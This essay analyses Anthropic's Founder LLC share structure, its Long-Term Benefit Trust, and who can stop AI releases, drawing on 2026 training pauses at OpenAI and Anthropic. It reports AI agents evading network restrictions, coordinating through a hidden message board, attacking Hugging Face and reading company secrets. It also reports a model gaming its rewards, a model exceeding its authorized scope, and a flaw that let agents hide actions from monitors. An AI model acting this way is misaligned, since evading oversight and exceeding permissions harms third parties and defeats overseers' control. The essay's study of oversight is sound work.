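General matters include shareholder proposals and the election of the other three directors. Two of them are Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who chairs the board. Anthropic had not named the third when Reuters saw a draft prospectus in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

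Google and Amazon hold Class N shares, which have no vote. If either company sells its shares to an unaffiliated buyer, they generally convert to voting Class A shares. Both companies still have influence as suppliers. Anthropic plans to spend $111 billion on Google's cloud and $110 billion on Amazon's, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted by thezvi. Anthropic also said in October that it would put 5% of its shares into a new charitable fund, for donations and possibly for direct help to people whose jobs AI has taken, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust that controls its board*.

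Employees get Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. An employee who has pledged none therefore has little or no voting power through this class, however much stock she owns.

### What the founders' share can decide

The Class F share's votes adjust so that they always make up 50.1% of the total, as Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains. If Class A holders have 7 billion votes, the Class F share has 7 billion × 50.1/49.9, or about 7.03 billion. If Anthropic then issues another billion Class A shares, the founders' share gains about a billion votes too. Selling new stock therefore can't dilute the founders' control, as it could at SpaceX or Meta.

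Each of the seven members of Founder LLC has one vote on how to use the share. A majority decides most questions, so on those any four members can direct the 50.1%. Dario Amodei and his sister would need the votes of two more founders. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out that Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, is not a member and has no vote.

The other 49.9% belongs to Class A holders, but not all of them are outside investors. The founders also own Class A shares, which give each of them 1.6% of the total vote after the offering, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If everybody votes, the possible alliances look like this:

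| Who votes together | Share of general votes |
|---|---|
| All seven founders | 61.3% |
| Four founders who control the Class F share | 56.5% |
| The other three founders and every other Class A holder | 43.5% |
| Every Class A holder except the founders | 38.7% |

If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F share generally follows the split among Class A votes, provided enough members took part. Outside investors therefore have the most influence when the founders disagree. Suppose one founder has left and the remaining six split three to three. If 60% of Class A votes favor a proposal, 60% of the Class F vote also counts in favor, and the proposal passes.

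None of these votes count toward the trust's four seats, so the trust could keep one of its directors in place even if every founder and every public shareholder opposed that director. The trust has no vote on the other three seats. Its board majority is only one seat, so if one of its four directors sides with the other three, they win 4–3. thezvi also notes that the rules for one of the trust's seats are more complicated than for the others, and losing that seat would leave the trust with three of the seven.

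Because the trust elects most of the board, Anthropic is a controlled company, like SpaceX. KSL reported that Anthropic has used the resulting exemption from Nasdaq's independence rules to put Daniela Amodei on its nominating committee. A founder whose seat depends on the founders' votes therefore helps oversee the board's composition.

Unlike Musk's protection at SpaceX, which has no end date, the founders' share at Anthropic will eventually end, although that may be decades away. Founders can lose their place in Founder LLC if they leave the company, sell too many shares or are removed for "cause". If fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it. Class E expires at the same time. The trust then keeps its four seats if Class T still exists, and Class A holders elect the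 other three directors. The board also divides into three groups with three-year terms, which makes it slower for a hostile buyer to replace the directors.

The founders have promised 80% of their Anthropic equity to charity. They could therefore keep all their votes while holding only a small economic stake, much as Musk could, although the rule against selling too many shares limits this somewhat.

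### A slow start

The lawyers who designed the trust as Anthropic's outside counsel wrote in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) that the company's founders expected AI to become immensely powerful, and that the trust would gain the right to elect a majority of the board "over time". It is a purpose trust, so the trustees manage it to achieve a purpose, which is the same as the company's, and have no particular beneficiaries to serve. They therefore don't have to favor anyone, but there is also no beneficiary to complain if they do their job badly.

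Anthropic's executives picked the first five trustees. In mid-2024 the trust elected one of the company's five directors, and it was due to gain the right to elect a second that July and a third in November, according to a discussion of *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. But its appointees became a majority only on April 14, 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes Anthropic's announcement of that change.

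The trust therefore had the right to choose a majority of the board for about 17 months before it did so. It had no deadline, and taking a few months to find the right director would be reasonable, but it is hard to explain 17 months that way at a company whose products changed as quickly as Anthropic's did.

### The trustees at the listing

Existing trustees now choose new ones in consultation with Anthropic, according to CIOL's *Anthropic Appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar to AI Oversight Trust*. The company can't impose a candidate, but it can tell the trustees whom it prefers. Its executives also picked the original trustees, who began this chain of appointments. The law scholar Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people in this way was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

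Two founding trustees, Kanika Bahl and Zachary Robinson, left the trust in January 2026, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's supreme court, joined. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. Cuéllar left in August, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined on October 21.

That left four trustees: Stubbs; Bernanke; Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; and Neil Buddy Shah, a global health leader who chairs the trust. Cuéllar's seat was still vacant, and there is no public sign that anyone had filled it by the time Anthropic went public four weeks later. At that point, two of the four had been trustees for less than five months.

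Cuéllar became Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer, reporting to Daniela Amodei, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic appoints Mariano-Florentino Cuellar as first global affairs chief*. Nothing suggests that the prospect of this job affected what he did as a trustee. But trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, and one who hopes to work there later has a reason to stay on good terms with its executives. Requiring trustees to wait two years after leaving the trust before taking a job at Anthropic would be a simple way to deal with this.

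thezvi thinks the trust looks like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. Its four members know a great deal about health programs, national security, economics and physics, and Stubbs uses AI tools every day in his research. None of them made a career in AI safety. OpenAI's nonprofit board now includes Paul Christiano, who did. A trustee without that background can still ask good questions about a test report, but will find it harder to notice which test is missing.

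### From an objection to a stopped release

Suppose three trustees think Anthropic is about to release a dangerous model and its chief executive disagrees. The trust doesn't manage the company and can't dismiss him directly, so the trustees would have to work through the board. Anthropic has published no timetable for this, so the times below are estimates. They assume that both the trustees and the directors decide by simple majority.

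| Step | Whose agreement it takes | At best | If there is resistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trustees decide to object | Three trustees | A day or two | Weeks, if they want more evidence |
| The trust persuades or replaces its directors | Three trustees | A day, if replacements are ready | Months |
| The board orders a delay | Four directors | A few hours | Several days, if directors want to hear from both sides |
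| The board replaces a chief executive who refuses | Four directors | A day, with a successor ready | Months |

The trustees first have to learn of the release. The 2023 charter entitled them to advance notice of certain board actions that could materially affect the business, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. If the chief executive approves a release under his own powers, the board may take no action that requires notice. Under Anthropic's 2025 safety policy, the trustees received reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, which partly filled this gap. Company staff write those reports, and the first prediction drawn from agency theory is that information from staff rarely leads overseers to refuse anything.

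With enough warning, the trustees would probably start by calling the directors they had elected. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members at the time of the filing were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. If those two took the objection seriously, they could ask for a board meeting the next day. Four directors could then order a delay without anyone losing their job.

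Replacing directors is difficult. If the trust removed one of its four without a successor ready, the board would be split 3–3, and an order to delay would probably fail. If it removed two, the three directors whom the founders elect would outnumber its remaining two. Before removing anyone, the trustees would therefore need to secretly recruit people willing to join a board in the middle of a dispute. The trust once took more than a year to fill its seats even without a dispute.

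If Dario Amodei refused the board's order, the directors could dismiss him as chief executive, but the founders' votes could keep him on the board. He might also keep his place in Founder LLC if he were dismissed without cause.

The other founders also hold many of the technical jobs that a new chief executive would depend on. Tom Brown is in charge of computing power, Jared Kaplan is the chief science officer and Sam McCandlish is the chief architect. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, most of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Anthropic's founders would have a reason not to walk out that OpenAI's staff didn't have. If five of the seven left and had no eligible successors, fewer than three would remain, and the countdown to the end of their voting share would begin.

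A long delay would also be expensive. Anthropic owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over the next seven to ten years, an average of about $1 billion a week, and it can't cancel most of those contracts. A delay wouldn't waste all of that money, because the chips could keep running older models. Anthropic also had nearly $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, enough to survive a delay of some months. The directors would still have to weigh a measurable cost against a danger they might not be able to prove.

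The trust is poorly suited to stopping a release that is a week away, unless its directors already share the trustees' concern. It has a better chance of influencing decisions that take months, such as a new safety policy or the choice of a chief executive, because it has time to find directors who agree with the trustees.

### Who can overrule the trust

For years the main criticism of the trust was that investors could take away its powers. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised this concern before the trust had elected most of its directors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a close reading of the earlier charter, found a clause under which Class T stock seemed to last until the trust gave it up, but called this reading "crazy" and saw a tension between two of the charter's articles.

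According to Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2026), there were two ways to amend the trust's provisions until November 2025. One required 75% of the voting power, excluding the trust's own shares, and the other involved majorities of the founders' and investors' stock. The site checks its entries with an AI model, so these details need some caution. In June, Fortune (2026) reported on a paper that found a supermajority of investors could still terminate the trust. The paper nonetheless described Anthropic's structure as better than OpenAI's.

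One argument for letting somebody overrule the trustees is that they choose their own successors and have no beneficiaries who could sue them. If they became corrupt or stopped turning up, and nobody could change the trust, the company would stay under their control indefinitely. Anthropic gave a similar reason in its prospectus, citing a need to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". But the same power could be used against trustees who were doing their job properly.

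The new share structure largely removes the danger from outside investors. Google and Amazon hold stock that normally has no vote, and the other outside holders have at most 38.7% of general votes, so they can't pass anything the founders oppose. Stokel-Walker says the structure would be very difficult to change because several parties have to agree.

But thezvi reads the prospectus as also allowing the founders and employees, acting together, to overrule the trust. If he is right, the people the trust is supposed to oversee could overrule it without the consent of any outside investor. That would be a serious weakness if management and staff agreed to release something the trustees considered dangerous.

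Requiring the employees' agreement still offers some protection. Most Class E votes go to people who have pledged stock to charity and so expect to gain less personally from a higher share price, although a charity that expects to receive their stock would also benefit from a higher price. Some of these people joined Anthropic because they worry about AI. But they work for the founders and might side with them, as OpenAI's staff sided with Altman.

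Anthropic has also planned for the trust ceasing to exist. KSL reported that if someone who doesn't share the mission gained control of Class T, directors would still have to follow the company's public benefit provisions. But those provisions give directors wide discretion, and the new holder could choose directors who would use it differently.

### The policy rewrite of February 2026

The trust should be better suited to decisions about safety policy than to decisions about releases. Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

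Under the previous version's rules, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the trust. The trustees therefore had a right to advise but no veto. Their advice is not public, and there is no sign that they objected.

The rewrite took effect seven weeks before the trust's appointees became a majority of the board, though the trust had been entitled to a majority since late 2024. If the trustees had used that right promptly, their appointees could have voted the rewrite down. Those directors might still have approved it, since a director can care a great deal about safety and still think a unilateral pause is a mistake.

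Anthropic argues that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones will set the pace. It took the same position in the prospectus, which thezvi reads to mean that it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. According to his summary, Anthropic also told investors that it would lose to its rivals if it failed to get AI to improve AI. A company that believes this has a strong reason not to promise a pause that its competitors haven't promised.

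Critics suspect that Anthropic gave up the pledge more because of commercial pressure than because of the argument about competitors. They point out that the pledge had won Anthropic trust, and that the company gave it up when keeping it might have become expensive. In Jensen and Meckling's terms, the pledge was a bond, but Anthropic's own board could vote to cancel it. The new condition is also hard to check, because Anthropic's managers are best placed to say whether the company has a significant lead.

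Anthropic can reply that it still makes some commercial sacrifices. It told investors that it had restricted who could use Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, and had decided not to build image and video generators. The Mythos Preview restrictions are the better example, because Anthropic said it made the second decision to save chips for research and safety, and a company short of chips might have done the same for purely commercial reasons. Anthropic also paused some training in August 2026, when it was no longer bound by its old pledge.

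Both explanations of the rewrite may be true. The argument about careless competitors is serious, and it also favors the course that makes Anthropic the most money. An independent body is most useful in this situation because its members lose nothing by accepting or rejecting the argument. The trustees were consulted, but the public has never learned whether the argument convinced them. If Anthropic proposes to loosen the policy again, the trust's four directors could vote the change down, as long as none of them sides with the other three.

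## The training pauses and the withheld release of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the summer and autumn of 2026, and OpenAI withheld a model it had planned to release. Directors, trustees and safety staff all formally had some influence over such decisions. But when the two companies publicly described their summer pauses, neither mentioned its board, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust.

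The pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's agents had been getting around network restrictions since May, and they also got into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. No person had directed the individual steps.

### What staff saw before July

OpenAI had warnings weeks earlier. According to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026), an internal team noticed in May that an agent was using an improvised message board and that agents were accessing the internet without permission. On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity, which responders traced to agents using the board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

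Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that OpenAI's engineers understood what they had seen in May only after an audit in July. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported that on July 20 the company shut down a service it used for training. The shutdown came about eight weeks after the first observation and 23 days after the alert.

The on-call staff could apparently have stopped the evaluation on June 27, but they did not understand what they were seeing. In May, more senior people could not make up for a team's lack of understanding because the team that saw the traffic did not alert them to its significance, as Greg Casar (2026), a member of Congress, noted in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The directors' legal right to stop a release did not help either, since a warning that staff consider minor is unlikely to reach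 a board.

In June, the on-call staff were uncertain and let the evaluation run. It is easy to blame them in hindsight, but if they halted work for every odd alert, researchers would soon press them to stop halting it. Under OpenAI's August rule on monitoring alerts, staff are supposed to pause an activity they can't clear.

Anthropic took longer to notice its own incidents. It told Casar that the earliest happened in April and went undetected for roughly three months. The company began reviewing its evaluation records on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Casar wrote that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. He also complained that the company had not fully answered his question about when staff must escalate an incident to leadership.

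### What the companies stopped and restarted

| Date | Decision | Scope | Named decider |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 7 | OpenAI slows work on Astra | Parts of the model's development and its release | None |
| August 18 (announcement) | OpenAI discloses a two-week pause | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment; its largest planned run stays on hold | None, though Altman defended the decision |
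| August 28 | OpenAI restarts the large run | Some smaller experimental runs stay on hold | None |
| August 31 (announcement) | Anthropic discloses its own pauses | Cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and higher-risk training environments | None |
| September 25 (announcement) | OpenAI discloses a second pause | Training and internal use of its most capable models | None |
| September 28 (press report) | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | The public release planned for October | None known |
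| October 1 | OpenAI ends the second pause | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | None |

The August slowdown had two causes: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model not involved in the attack, might have Critical hacking ability under OpenAI's safety framework. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI did not give exact dates for the two-week pause. On September 1, it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the large run after putting new security requirements in place.

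Anthropic paused external cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and stopped using higher-risk training environments for several weeks. The evaluations and most of the training had resumed by the time it published *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Nolan (2026) called Anthropic the second of the leading laboratories to reveal such a pause. In mid-August, Anthropic had said that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It had probably already stopped using some environments by then, though the public learned this only later. That would not contradict its statement, because a company can stop using some training environments and keep training the model in others.

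The start date of OpenAI's second pause is harder to establish. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) placed the decision on Friday, September 25, hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI later said that it had resumed work on October 1 after an 11-day pause. That puts the start around September 20, five days before the public learned of it. OpenAI attributed the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access, not to the agents' behavior on government websites.

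The public also learned late that the pause was over. OpenAI disclosed the restart on October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Training had resumed three weeks earlier, so outsiders who thought the restart premature had no chance to object beforehand.

On September 28, Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called the original Astra its most aligned model to date, partly because it was much better than its predecessor at staying within scope.

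### Who might have decided

OpenAI's safety framework requires the company to halt development at the Critical level until it has specified safeguards. On August 7 OpenAI had only preliminary evidence that Astra was Critical, so it slowed down before the rule clearly applied. On September 1 it announced in one post that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. By then it had restarted the large run for future versions of Astra. The public record therefore shows no point at which the rule alone forced management to stop.

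If OpenAI followed its framework, Altman or his delegate made the release decision. The framework is less useful for determining who paused the training. Altman defended the pause on X, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act "if we felt that model capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment". It's hard to imagine the pause happening without his agreement, but someone else may have proposed it.

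The Safety and Security Committee may have been involved in private, since the public learned of its two earlier requests for delays only from its chair's testimony. A committee can also have influence without acting, if executives stop because they expect it to object. But no public evidence shows that the committee or Anthropic's trust ordered any of the decisions in the table. On the available evidence, executives acted before either body had to.

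Safety and security staff had a clearer role in smaller stops, particularly at Anthropic. In February, Anthropic noticed that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, was learning to game its rewards. One sign was that the model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy. In April, it froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, and required staff to certify each repaired environment before using it again.

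The same month, Anthropic's security team directed a company-wide effort to improve defenses, which took priority over research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their old jobs. Of these events, this is the best evidence that specialists below the chief executive can interrupt commercial work, though a reassignment on that scale almost certainly needed his approval.

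### Do internal checks work?

On a favorable reading, the companies did what a careful developer should. They found dangerous behavior, stopped, repaired their systems and restarted in stages. This was expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research", and both it and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. Before resuming training, OpenAI fixed the weaknesses they had used.

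The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra also supports this reading. OpenAI had launched the flattering GPT-4o update despite its testers' doubts, but this time it gave up a planned release after unfavorable tests. Either the test results were binding, or they persuaded whoever had the power to block the launch.

On the less favorable reading, stopping still depends on the chief executive's consent. Management announced every large pause, set the conditions for ending it and judged whether it had met them. OpenAI said in September that it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It had earlier promised to slow or stop work on systems "we find ourselves unable to sufficiently safeguard". Both statements leave the decision to OpenAI, which wants to continue.

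The internal checks also worked badly at the start. OpenAI's staff let the June evaluation continue, and Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". At Anthropic, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training environments as false alarms. By late August, OpenAI was also under considerable outside pressure. Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed it, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. The effect of this pressure cannot be separated from that of the company's own caution.

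A case in which somebody stopped a chief executive who wanted to continue would distinguish the two readings, but none is publicly known from these months. Altman and Amodei had both spoken in favor of slowing down, and the stops were short enough that investors and employees had little reason to resist them. The favorable reading seems right about small stops, which staff or software can now make under standing rules. For example, Anthropic's new monitor blocks an agent's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, without waiting for an executive. The second reading fits the evidence better for a long halt to a company's most important model, because the only people known to have agreed to the big pauses are the people who run the companies.

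### The four requirements of "Who Can Say No?"

In *Who Can Say No?*, published in October 2026, Rosenbacke and colleagues ask who inside a company can stop a system, who outside it checks the decision, and what happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it. They accept an answer only if it contains four things:

1. **A named decider.** This must be an identifiable person with defined authority, whom others can later ask for reasons. A committee or a job title is not enough.
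2. **A date.** The company must say when the arrangement took effect or will do so.
3. **A number.** Somebody else must be able to measure it. Examples include how many decisions people challenged, how many changed as a result, and how long the checking took.
4. **A stop that someone has used or tested.** If nobody has, the company should admit it.

As far as the public record shows, no decision in the table meets the first requirement. The record of dates is better but incomplete. OpenAI gave exact dates for its two restarts, while Anthropic said only that its training pause had lasted "several weeks".

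OpenAI and Anthropic published many figures, but few of the kind Rosenbacke and colleagues ask for. OpenAI disclosed how long its pauses lasted and what its monitoring cost. Anthropic disclosed the share of environments it had flagged and told Casar that it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. Neither company reported how often an objection had changed a decision, a count the researchers consider more informative than the number of stops, because many stops can mean either alert supervisors or careless work earlier on.

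Both companies meet the fourth requirement because they did stop training. But the requirement doesn't distinguish a chief executive who pauses his own project from a safety officer who pauses it against his wishes. If Altman had signed and dated the August decision and attached a suitable number, it would have met all four requirements even if nobody else at OpenAI could have made it. The test is therefore better at showing who has to answer for a decision than whether anyone independent could have made a different one.

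Naming deciders could also go wrong if companies used it to blame junior staff. A careless version of the rule would have put an on-call engineer's name on the June 27 decision. Rosenbacke and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring the named person to be senior and by having reviewers judge how the person decided, not the outcome. They also want the records to cover early decisions, including which incidents staff classed as minor. Such a record might have helped in June, because a senior person would have had to put their name to the decision to let the evaluation continue.

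The paper's third question applies well to Anthropic that spring, when the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. The paper calls such unfinished checking "review debt". It proposes that companies publish how long each new generation of model took to build and how long an independent team took to check it, along with a rule for what the team must finish before the next step. The paper admits that the length of a review does not determine its quality, and that no theory it cites proves its proposals would work.

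### What embedded evaluators could see and stop

In September, Amodei and Altman promised outside evaluators permanent access much like an employee's, though Anthropic's agreement with the nonprofit METR excludes the designs of its models. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

Permanent access would be a large improvement on what investigators had that summer. OpenAI let three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, investigate the Hugging Face attack, but it set the terms and let them examine only one week of the agents' activity. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that they could read the agents' logs only in OpenAI's offices, where they spent six days. They learned of the agents' complex organization only on the last day.

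The researchers could not read all the material in that time, so they used AI models to analyze more than 1,000 very long transcripts, and found that the rogue agents' reasoning often swayed those models. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, said the investigation had arguably missed the most important part, the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own infrastructure. An evaluator stationed permanently at the company could have gone back to the logs the following week and, unless the contract excluded it, asked about that intrusion without waiting for a new invitation.

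Access helps outsiders find problems. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their findings on October 22.

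But the evaluators' promised access doesn't include the power to stop anything. Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model, and Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that bank supervisors have three things these evaluators lack: pay that the bank doesn't control, a known series of steps from a question to a warning to an order, and the power to act at the end, for instance by freezing a product. An evaluator who finds a dangerous training run can tell the staff, the executives, and perhaps the public, but only someone at the company can stop the run.

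The paper proposes paying evaluators from a pooled fund and giving one of them, who doesn't report to the chief executive, a contractual right to halt three actions: starting a training run above a set size, releasing a model above a set level of capability, and letting autonomous agents operate outside a closed test environment. The laboratories would have to agree, and they could define these actions so narrowly that the right never applied. Even a broad power helps only if its holder uses it. The Swiss financial regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and had extensive powers over it, but didn't use the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023.

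In May 2026, a right to halt the agents would have helped little unless the evaluator had recognized the danger, and OpenAI's own engineers missed it despite having full access. An outsider whose only job was to look for signs of danger might have done better. By June 27 there was an alert to investigate, and an evaluator with that right could have stopped the evaluation about two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, even if the on-call staff disagreed.
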